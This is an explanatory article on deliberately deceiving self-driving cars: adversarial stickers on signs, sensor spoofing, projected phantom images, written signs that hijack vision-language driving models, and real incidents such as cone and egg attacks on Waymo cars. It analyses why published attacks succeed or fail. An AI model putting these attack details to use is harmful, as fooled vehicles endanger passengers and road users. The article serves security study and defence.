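# Training self-driving cars against deliberate deception, and where such training stops helping

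## What does it mean to deceive a self-driving car?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. It tracks the surroundings through sensors, chooses a path, and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Several companies in the United States and China run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. One of them is Waymo, which grew out of a 2009 Google project. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 vehicles and gave over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026.

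To deceive a self-driving car is to deliberately make it act on a false or misleading picture of the road. People can deceive human drivers too, because drivers trust that the highway authority put up a stop sign and that a row of cones marks roadwork. Software gives them more openings, because it can fail on things that no person would get wrong. The term also covers, a little awkwardly, people who falsify nothing but exploit the car's caution by stepping in front of it.

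An obvious remedy is to train the car on such tricks. Researchers already do a version of this, called adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks generated against it. Whether this can work depends on where in the car a trick takes effect and whether the right answer is available at that point.

### From sensors to steering

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three main kinds of sensor on the company's cars. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, with millimetre precision by the company's account. Cameras capture the wording of signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures how fast things move, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Lidar therefore detects a stop sign only as a flat plate on a post, and the car relies on its cameras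 to detect the red colour and the four letters.

Software processes this data in stages. Perception turns the measurements into a description of the scene, such as a stop sign 40 metres ahead, a cyclist on the right and a parked van. Prediction estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses the description and these estimates to pick a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. If perception mistakes the stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the car will drive through the junction even if every later stage works correctly. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that later stages can even amplify such an error, since they build on perception's output with little or no human oversight.

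Waymo's cars also have a detailed stored map, which the company treats as another input alongside the live sensors. Waymo says the map lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. The map can give a car reason to expect a permanent sign that someone has covered up, but it won't include a sign that appeared this morning.

Self-driving cars can also get help from remote human agents. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that meets an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site and sends an agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent checks live camera feeds and a 3D view of the scene, then answers. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path, which the driving software may accept or reject. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. They respond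 to requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously, so nothing would prompt a request if a car misread a sign with full confidence.

Human advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but none would tell him how often remote staff step in. Several said that when the connection fails, the car heads for a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state, typically at the side of the road.

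An end-to-end system replaces separate perception, prediction and planning stages with a single network that turns images into driving commands, with no list of objects in between. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1988 system, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues place Tesla's camera-only software in the same line. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai criticised rivals' growing reliance on such designs, arguing that even the best models still hallucinate and a moving car has no refresh button. He has a competing product to sell, but the engineering point seems sound. Unlike a pure end-to-end network, a staged system produces an intermediate output, such as "stop sign, 40 metres", that engineers can inspect and software can compare with the map.

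Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between an end-to-end network and a system of separate modules. Engineers can train the components together, but the system also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks each proposed path, which Waymo says means testing it against physical limits and traffic law. This check should reject a path into a wall, but it will catch a missed stop sign only if it receives data about the sign from a source other than the misled camera.

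The newest component is the vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Waymo uses one for scenes that need interpretation, such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash or a burning vehicle beside an unobstructed lane. The model is too slow to steer the car, so its output guides the faster parts of the system. It also adds a new weakness, because a model that can follow written instructions may follow ones written by someone trying to deceive the car.

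### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The same trick can have very different consequences depending on whether a human is ready to step in. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, according to SAE's chart (2021). From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. At level 3, a person must still take over when the system prompts them, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. Level 4 systems, such as SAE's example of a local driverless taxi, run without a driver under limited conditions.

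For deception, it is useful to divide these systems slightly differently. Driver assistance covers any system that needs a human ready to take over, including level 3, while driverless operation has no human driver in the car. Brand names blur this distinction. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out. If a doctored sign fools an assistance system, the driver may still catch the error if they are paying attention. In a driverless car, only other software can catch it, or perhaps a remote agent if the car sends a query. A successful attack on one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the other.

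### Why malice differs from bad luck

Self-driving cars can miss stop signs even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists signs blown over by the wind, junctions missing a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests both accidental and deliberate interference in a driving simulator. In one run, a tree partly hid a stop sign in extreme weather, and perception failed to give reliable information at a safe distance. In another, the researchers altered the sign, and perception was again highly vulnerable.

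Rain and an attacker may cause the same outcome, but only the attacker looks for the weakest point. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, showed the difference with artificial snow. When they laid simulated flakes at random over ordinary photographs, the image classifiers they tested still mostly worked. They then used an optimiser to adjust the intensity and direction of the flakes to push a classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. The optimised snow was lighter than the random snow but did far more damage, causing high-confidence errors. These were not road scenes, so the size of the effect on a car is unknown. But for a car too, the arrangement of a disturbance can matter more than its amount.

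*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so random testing is very unlikely to distinguish this system from one that never fails. The difference matters little if the bad input arises only by chance, but an attacker who finds that input can put it up at a junction where every passing car meets it.

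Average and worst-case performance are therefore different quantities. A tester can estimate the average by sampling situations and taking the mean. The worst case is the result of the most harmful change the attacker could make, and usually nobody can compute it exactly. Waymo's 200 million miles are evidence about the average, which includes the effects of any attempts people made to interfere with the cars.

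No defence could withstand every change an attacker might make, so security researchers set limits with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who tampers with a stop sign may want the car to misread it in any way, or specifically as "Speed Limit 45". The attacker may know the network's every parameter or nothing about it, and may be able to add only a few stickers or to alter the whole junction. A claim that a car is robust means little without a threat model, because no experiment could prove it false.

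Researchers have often made odd assumptions about the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues complain that much of the work on defences assumes an attacker who may make only tiny changes to a sign, when a real one could put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Carlini and colleagues add, in a footnote, that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. The attacker in these studies is thus more skilled than a vandal but much more restricted, so a defence that succeeds in tests may not stop a real attack.

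The threat model should also allow for an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method to get round it. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against attackers who do not adapt as "of very limited utility". It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a better model on them. When the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished model and design against it. A car company faces both situations, because it can retrain on tricks it has already seen, but attackers can study each version it releases until the next update.

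### Five kinds of deception

The tricks fall into five kinds, which differ in the information a car would need to respond correctly. A stop sign can illustrate four of them.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts the classic demonstration, in which Evtimov and colleagues computed a pattern of stickers that made a classifier read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in a stationary laboratory test. A person still reads the altered sign without trouble. Such a sign is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads what a person reads correctly. (Gilmer and colleagues use the term more widely, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.) The correct response is still to stop, and the image contains all the information the car needs to do so.

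An illegitimate cue is a real or realistic traffic cue that someone places without the authority to do so. For example, a prankster might stand in the road holding up a genuine-looking stop sign. The car recognizes the sign correctly, so there is no perception error to fix. It should stop because a person is in front of it, but it should not treat the sign as binding for as long as the prankster holds it up. It should find out whether the person has authority and, if not, move on once the way is clear. The image may contain hints of authority, such as a works van or a high-visibility vest, but it can't confirm that authority because a prankster can bring those too.

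Sensor spoofing sends a false physical signal to the car's sensors without altering the stop sign. Laser pulses might disturb the lidar's outline of the plate and post, or a false satellite-positioning signal might place the car one street over on its stored map, where no stop sign is marked. The car should still stop at the real sign and discount the sensor that disagrees with the rest. If it cannot resolve the disagreement, it should slow down and come to a safe halt. The corrupted signal alone may not contain the information needed, but an untouched camera image still shows the sign. The car therefore needs to compare sources, and at least one of them must be uncorrupted. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues judge industry practice against attacks on satellite positioning, lidar and radar to be relatively mature, and more mature than practice against attacks on vision.

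A written instruction can deceive a driving system that reads text. For example, someone fixes a board beneath a stop sign telling cars to carry on, and a vision-language model takes the words as an order. *CHAI* (2025), short for "command hijacking", tested such signs on a driving system that reads language, including tests of printed signs with robotic vehicles. The car should stop at the stop sign regardless of what the board says.

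However, a self-driving car can't simply ignore all written words. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a board reading "TURN RIGHT" that guides the car round a roadblock in one scene and sends it off a cliff in another. The paper calls ignoring the helpful board a fail-closed error and obeying the harmful one a fail-open error. The image shows the words and may well show the roadblock or the cliff, but it doesn't show who put the board up.

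People can also act against a self-driving car through movement alone, without using a sign. A pedestrian might step out to force a stop, or a driver might cut across and brake hard. The car should avoid a collision whatever the other person's motive, and its sensors provide the positions and speeds it needs to do so. The image doesn't show the motive, but the car doesn't need it for the first second or two. Motive starts to matter once the car has stopped and the pedestrian is still standing there, because waiting is right if they have dropped their shopping but may be wrong if they want to get to the passenger.

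## What have people actually done to driverless cars?

People have stopped driverless cars with traffic cones, blocked them with their bodies and their own vehicles, and burned several of them. Most reported cases involve Waymo. When people deceived the cars, they nearly always used an illegitimate cue or hostile movement. None of the best-known incidents involved the other three kinds of deception (adversarial examples, sensor spoofing and written instructions).

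### Cones and false signs

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a group of anonymous activists in San Francisco, ran a protest called the "Week of Cone". They put a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car, and the car stopped. A KQED reporter watched one car's side lights start flashing orange, and the car then sat still in the road. The group told supporters to pick only empty cars.

The activists said that cars from Waymo and Cruise, a rival then owned mostly by General Motors, blocked buses and emergency vehicles. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that they timed the protest to a regulator's vote on letting both firms operate around the clock. San Francisco's fire chief had similar complaints, saying that some driverless cars had run over fire hoses. Her department had logged 66 incidents with the cars since May 2022. Cruise told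 Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion. Waymo called the protest vandalism and promised to notify the police, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*.

It isn't clear exactly why a cone on the bonnet works. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. Others have suggested the cone blocks the cameras. Waymo told The Drive that the activists had misunderstood how its cars operate.

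What training can do depends on why the cone stops the car. If the software takes the cone for roadworks, engineers could train the car to recognise that a cone on its own bonnet doesn't close a lane. If the cone blocks a camera, the car has lost part of its view and is probably right to stop. Even if the car recognised the prank, it might be right to stay put, because a loose cone could fall into the path of a cyclist. Better recognition might therefore get help to the car sooner without getting it moving again.

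In 2024, a man wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign got a Waymo car to stop for him. A car should stop for anyone standing in its way, so the stunt is weak evidence that the shirt had any effect unless the car responds differently to the same man in a plain shirt. If the shirt was the cause, this is one of the easier mistakes to correct through training, because the image shows that the sign is on a person's chest.

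In May 2026, residents of a street in Atlanta put out a child's toy road sign to keep driverless cars off their street, and the sign confused the cars. The sign was an illegitimate cue, but the residents acted without malice, so a training set that labelled the scene "malicious" would be wrong about them. The car has to determine whether the sign is binding, which depends little on the residents' motive.

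### The Denver cones and eggs

The longest-running known case began in Denver in September 2026, when Waymo opened its service there. A bearded man with a ponytail would stop a Waymo car by pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of it, then take orange cones from his boot, place them around the Waymo and pelt it with eggs. Sometimes he threw the eggs from his own seat, according to the police report that Tangermann quotes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026).

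Unlike the cones, which are an illegitimate cue, the Corolla is a real obstacle, so stopping for it is correct and no training should change that. The cones' effect is clearest when the man drives away and leaves them behind, as he occasionally does according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. The road may then be clear apart from a few cones that a human driver would get out and move. A driverless car can't do that, and one trained to push past cones could end up in a real excavation. Waymo has already had to recall cars over their handling of closed lanes.

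A Waymo investigator told the police that the company had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same man. That is a lot for a local fleet of just over 100 cars. At least one car was carrying a passenger, who said he was more shocked than scared, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site summarising a *New York Times* report. Waymo had to take the cars out of service for professional cleaning, but nobody reported permanent damage.

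Waymo reported seven of the incidents to the police and sought criminal charges. Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert declined to bring them, calling it a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," his office's spokesman, Matt Jablow, told the *Denver Post*. Jablow later said the office was gathering evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office on a legal way to stop the man. The investigation was still open on 3 December, when Stumpf wrote *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

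News outlets disagree about the cost, which matters because prosecutors based their decision on the absence of damage. Tangermann and Jalopnik both put the total for all incidents so far at about $2,000. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, reports cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a *Daily Mail* story, gives about $800 per incident, rising to $2,000 with downtime and labour.

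Published accounts don't settle whether cleaning cost $2,000 in total for 30 incidents or $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. The per-vehicle figure looks more plausible, because a $2,000 total works out to about $67 per incident, which seems low for professional cleaning. At the per-vehicle rate, the total would be between $24,000 and $60,000. More outlets give $2,000 as the total, but this is weak evidence because they mostly draw on the same few newspaper reports.

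Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, argued that the losses probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief, according to Head Topics. Prosecutors would have to prove that the man knowingly damaged someone else's property. On that view, what Waymo paid for cleaning could matter more than his trapping the cars, sometimes with people inside.

### Blocking, swarming and burning

In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stopped a Waymo car to harass the woman inside. She told 404 Media that one of them stood in front of the car at a red light and gestured for her to call him, while a message on the car's screen said help would come shortly. The men blocked the car for several minutes. It remained stalled when they left, and drove on after she pressed the support button.

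This incident involved hostile movement but no false cue. The car was right not to drive into the man, so training it to be bolder would be dangerous. The delay after the men had gone is a separate problem, which software or a remote agent could fix by detecting sooner that the way was clear.

In March 2018, a driver in Tempe, Arizona, tailgated a Waymo test car and tried to force it off the road, according to Phoenix New Times' *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too*. A Waymo employee was at the wheel, so the incident is weak evidence of how a driverless car would have responded.

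In a prank reported in October 2025, about 50 people ordered Waymo rides to the same dead-end street at the same time. Each car drove to a customer, as it was supposed to. The deception worked on the booking system, so it fits none of the five kinds, and training on road scenes wouldn't help. The obvious defence is to limit how many cars the company sends to one street at once.

The most expensive attacks involved no deception. During protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids in June 2025, people smashed the windscreens of Waymo cars and set some on fire. A company representative said at least six cars had been damaged, according to Fortune (2025), which gave an estimate of $150,000 to $200,000 per car. If all six were beyond repair, the loss would have been about $900,000 to $1.2 million. Waymo paused its service in part of downtown.

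In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo car after someone threw a firework inside. The car had no passengers, and Waymo reported no injuries. Fortune (2024) found it hard to tell whether the crowd was hostile to driverless cars or celebrating. Destroying the car required no understanding of its software, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that researchers assume unrealistic attackers.

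### Charges and lawsuits

Prosecutors have acted mainly when someone damaged property. In July 2024, San Francisco's district attorney charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism for alleged attacks on Waymo cars over three days in June. The cars' cameras recorded all of them, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin*. The defendant pleaded not guilty.

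Waymo also sued that defendant and a second person. Neither had responded when The Independent covered the lawsuits. Winning could let Waymo recover repair costs and might discourage others, but the filings show only that the company was willing to sue.

Another San Francisco case, if the allegations are true, raises doubts about how well charges deter people. In August 2025, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo cars. They alleged that he dived onto the bonnet of one car on 4 July and put a cone on its sensors, and that on 11 August he stamped in the windscreen of another with a passenger inside. Silicon Valley Daily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, he was on release in other felony cases at the time, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo car. The district attorney's office said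 it would ask the court to hold him until trial.

A cone over a car's sensors blocks information without sending a false signal, so it isn't sensor spoofing. A car can usually detect a blocked sensor more easily than one that is giving wrong readings.

Three of the four counts in that case were for damage above $400. If cleaning in Denver really cost $800 per car, each egging would have exceeded that amount. Colorado has its own law, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the Denver man committed a crime, but it may help explain why prosecutors in the two cities could treat attacks on the same company so differently. Trapping a car behind cones for half an hour, unlike breaking its windscreen, may leave no visible damage to use as evidence.

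Identifying suspects is less of an obstacle, because driverless cars film their surroundings constantly. The police in Denver had photographs, video and the Corolla's registration, though the man's name was still not public in early December. The footage may be useful evidence after an attack, but it doesn't free a trapped car.

### Why the counts are poor

There may be no public register of all such interference. Companies in the United States must report crashes to federal regulators, and California also requires reports of crashes that cause property damage, however small. These rules don't cover a car that stops because someone put a cone on it, since it hasn't crashed. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near-misses as well, but the bill failed, according to SFist (2026).

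Police records also have large gaps. Waymo reported only seven of roughly 30 incidents in Denver to the police. Fortune found that after the fires in Los Angeles, the police weren't sure whether anyone had filed an incident report. Near Phoenix, a man threw eggs at several Waymo cars, and the human backup drivers didn't want the police to contact them. The public learned of that case from police reports that a newspaper obtained under state records law, according to Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars*.

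Independent registers help a little, but counting attacks from them would be hard. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page lists the harassment case from September 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Drives Into Police Standoff and Faces Community Backlash* (2025), has an AI-generated summary that combines a car driving into a police operation in Los Angeles with complaints about noise and light from Waymo's charging sites in Santa Monica. Someone counting entries would count these unrelated events as one, and neither was a deliberate attack on a car.

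Many other cases become public only because somebody filmed them, and people are more likely to post a clip of a trick that works than of one that fails. Videos can show that a trick has worked at least once, but they can't be used to calculate its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error. Waymo's investigator could link about 30 incidents to one man, so the company evidently keeps detailed records of interference and is better placed to estimate that rate.

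The public record also doesn't show whether an adversarial example has ever caused a crash on a public road. One federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a January 2026 collision in San Francisco involving a Waymo car and a traffic cone. The published version omits the day and the street names, so an outsider would struggle to match it to a video or a police file.

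A doctored sign would be even harder to identify from such a report. If stickers changed how a car's software read a stop sign and the car drove through the junction, the report might record only that the car failed to stop. To find the cause, an investigator would need to recover the sign, or good images of it, and test the same version of the software on them. Otherwise, a successful attack could look like an ordinary perception failure, so the lack of a famous case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

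## Do fake signs and false sensor signals fool real vehicles?

Fake signs and false sensor signals sometimes fool real vehicles, but much less often than they fool the models researchers build for experiments. Most published tests involve research models, driver-assistance systems or experimental vehicles, so they provide little evidence about driverless taxis.

Results in this field come from three levels that are easy to confuse, and an attack that works perfectly at one level can fail completely at the next. At the lowest level, a recognition model gives a wrong answer about an image or a laser scan. At the next, the error persists through the rest of the car's software, which may combine many images and several sensors. At the highest, a vehicle in traffic does something wrong, such as driving through a junction without stopping.

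The consequences also depend on the type of error. A hiding attack makes a system miss a real sign or object, and a car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign or object that isn't there, and a false stop sign may make the car brake for no reason with another car close behind.

### Stickers and posters

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the well-known "Speed Limit 45" sticker experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Black and white stickers on a road sign, which looked like ordinary graffiti, fooled their classifier in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then fixed a phone camera to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8% of the sampled video frames.

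Fooling a classifier with a sticker on a real sign is harder than altering a digital image. An attacker who edits a file can change every pixel slightly, and the classifier receives exactly that file. A sticker stays the same while the camera's view of it changes. It covers only a few pixels from far away, looks squashed from the side, and shifts in colour under sunlight. A printer also can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint change. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that would push the classifier towards "Speed Limit 45" on average over many views of the sign, with a penalty for making the pattern too large.

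The result still showed only that the attack could fool a classifier on its own. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew all its parameters. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser cropping, the classifier gave the wrong answer they wanted in about 70% of cases and a wrong answer of any kind in about 90%.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, thought the cropping made the attack look much stronger than it was. A classifier only labels an image that has already been cropped, but a car needs a detector, which finds the sign in a whole street scene and then labels it. They ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original images and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as normal ones.

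They suggested that detectors are harder to attack because a detector places the box around a sign imprecisely, so the pattern lands in a slightly different position each time. That may be true, but later the same year Lu and two of his co-authors published an attack that hid stop signs from a detector. In 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by Eykholt's group, showed that either stickers or a full poster could make a detector miss stop signs.

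Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, altered company logos and simple home-made signs so that a classifier read them as traffic signs, which is a kind of appearing attack. They drove towards the printed signs at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen, starting 25 metres away. This time the software found the signs by itself. Among frames where it detected a sign, it gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.5% for the home-made signs, 92.8% for altered traffic signs and 52.5% for the logos.

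Those percentages leave out every frame in which the software found no sign. They also come from designs that had already done well in simulation, where the home-made signs as a group succeeded only 18.7% of the time. Selecting the best designs is fair when measuring danger, since a real attacker would do the same, but it would be misleading when estimating how often a typical design works.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried lenticular printing, the ridged plastic used for postcards that change as you tilt them. A driver might see one sign while a camera mounted at a different height captures another. In an indoor test, their software correctly classified whichever sign was visible from the camera's position. Adversarial training has no error to correct here, because the model already classifies the image it receives correctly.

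### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found only two earlier papers that had tested such patterns on cars people could buy, and each tested a single model. For their own tests, they borrowed or rented four models from 2023 or 2024. They don't reveal which four, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

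One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave Wang and colleagues five functions to attack. They tried three hiding attacks that had already worked on models unknown to the attacker. One was RP2, from Eykholt's group in 2018. The other two, which Wang and colleagues call SIB and FTE, came from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and Jia and colleagues' *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

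All of these were transfer attacks, in which the researchers designed each pattern on a public model and then used it on a car whose software they couldn't inspect. They made every pattern once with YOLO and once with Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two models and five functions make 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%. FTE had the highest published success rate, at 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed against all four cars here.

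Both successful attacks were on stop-sign recognition in the same car, C2, the only car tested that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs. RP2 succeeded when the researchers designed its pattern using Faster R-CNN as a stand-in for the car's own model, and SIB succeeded when they used YOLO. Each attack failed with the other stand-in. Neither attack affected C2's reading of speed limits.

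The 6.67% average over four cars is reassuring only if the attacker has to guess which patterns work. Someone who wants to attack C2 can rent one, try all six stop-sign patterns in an empty car park and keep the two that work. Wang and colleagues tested each vehicle in only a little over two hours. The attacker could then expect those patterns to work on other cars of the same model with the same software, at least in similar conditions, so the success rate on C2 matters much more to them than the average.

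With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 combinations that failed could involve a moderately effective attack. But 84 failures without a single success would be extremely unlikely if the attacks usually had a decent chance of working. Wang and colleagues also claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure looks too high because it counts all sales by all five candidate brands, including the one they didn't test.

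The cars drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park where the tests took place. The low speed probably made it harder to hide a sign. From 50 metres away, a car at 5 mph has more than 20 seconds to detect the sign, while a car at 30 mph has less than four. The attacks might therefore succeed more often at normal speeds than the 6.67% measured in these tests.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the stop sign had not appeared on the driver's display by the time the car passed it. This is a system-level result on a driver-assistance function. It doesn't show that the car would have driven through a junction, because the human driver was still responsible for stopping.

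### Why stored signs change the odds

Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars often kept a sign stored after it was out of view. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, and waited 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars still had the sign stored after a minute and cleared it only when they passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

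This sign memory makes sense because a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view. But it makes hiding attacks harder, because they have to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, and appearing attacks easier, because they have to work only once.

A car that remembers the signs it detects is harder to fool by hiding a sign but easier to fool with a false one. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance must succeed all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each chance needs to succeed just once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The much weaker attack is nearly twice as likely to succeed overall.

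Real chances are not independent, because a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. If all ten results were always the same, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, the same rates as at a single moment. For most attacks, the success rate is probably between these figures and the ones above.

Wang and colleagues' own measures follow the same logic but use a different success rate at each distance. They divide the approach into n segments and measure the share of frames, f, in which the attack works in each one. The number of chances isn't fixed at ten either. It is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. The measures are:

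- Hiding: f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)
- Appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

With ten segments, ten chances and the same f everywhere, these reduce to the simple example. They multiply probabilities in the same way, so they also assume independence.

The result depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiment showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph with a detection range of 30 metres, the car gets about two chances to store the sign if t is one second, and about 45 if t is 0.05 seconds. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would then succeed for the whole approach about 79% of the time with the longer t and about 1% with the shorter one. Wang and colleagues average over values of t from 0.05 seconds to one second and over three common speeds. This is sensible, but the figures below therefore describe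 a range of imagined cars instead of any particular one.

They printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors on research models and calculated the results with and without memory:

| Hiding attack | Known model, average over frames | Known model, with memory | Unknown models, average over frames | Unknown models, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
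| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Oddly, two of the attacks do better with memory when the attacker doesn't know the model. This may be because the last two columns average over six models, so a single model can raise the average if an attack hides the sign from it at every distance.

Memory instead makes appearing attacks more successful. When each frame was judged separately, SIB's appearing attack on a known model worked about a third as often as its hiding attack. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Against unknown models, the rates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

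Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on production cars, though. C1, the only car that stored nothing in the test, resisted every attack, while C2, the car that two attacks fooled, had sign memory. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and the calculations support that, but the cars' recognition models must also differ in other ways that affect whether attacks succeed.

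Counting a late detection as a failed attack is also a problem. RP2 hid the stop sign from the model it was designed for in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car would therefore probably detect the sign just before reaching it, and the measure would count the attack as a failure. But a car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, even braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, so it would display the sign and still end up in the junction. A measure for automated driving should record whether the car detects the sign in time to stop.

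Memory also affects what training can achieve. Suppose that, in the ten-chance example, training against printed patterns halved both attacks' success rates at each chance. The hiding attack's overall success rate would fall from 35% to about 0.03%, but the appearing attack's would fall only from 65% to 40%. On a car with memory, a moderately better model could therefore stop nearly all hiding attacks, but planted signs would remain a serious problem.

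A planted sign doesn't need a computed pattern to fool a car. The memory experiment used ordinary signs, and displaying a stop sign for one second left it in the car's records a minute after it was gone. Someone holding up a real sign at the roadside could presumably do the same, and a better-trained recognition model would only identify that sign more reliably.

### Projected images and infrared light

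In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, which is two or three frames for a camera that takes 20 a second. A Tesla driving on its Autopilot assistance system stopped in the middle of the road. The Tesla also braked for an image of a pedestrian that they projected onto the road.

The tests covered a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's hardware, as well as the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance system that gave false notifications in response to the images. Unlike the sticker results, the Tesla stops show an effect on how a production car drives. The tests prove that a brief image could stop a real car, but they are old and Tesla has changed its software a great deal since then, so they don't show whether an image would stop one today.

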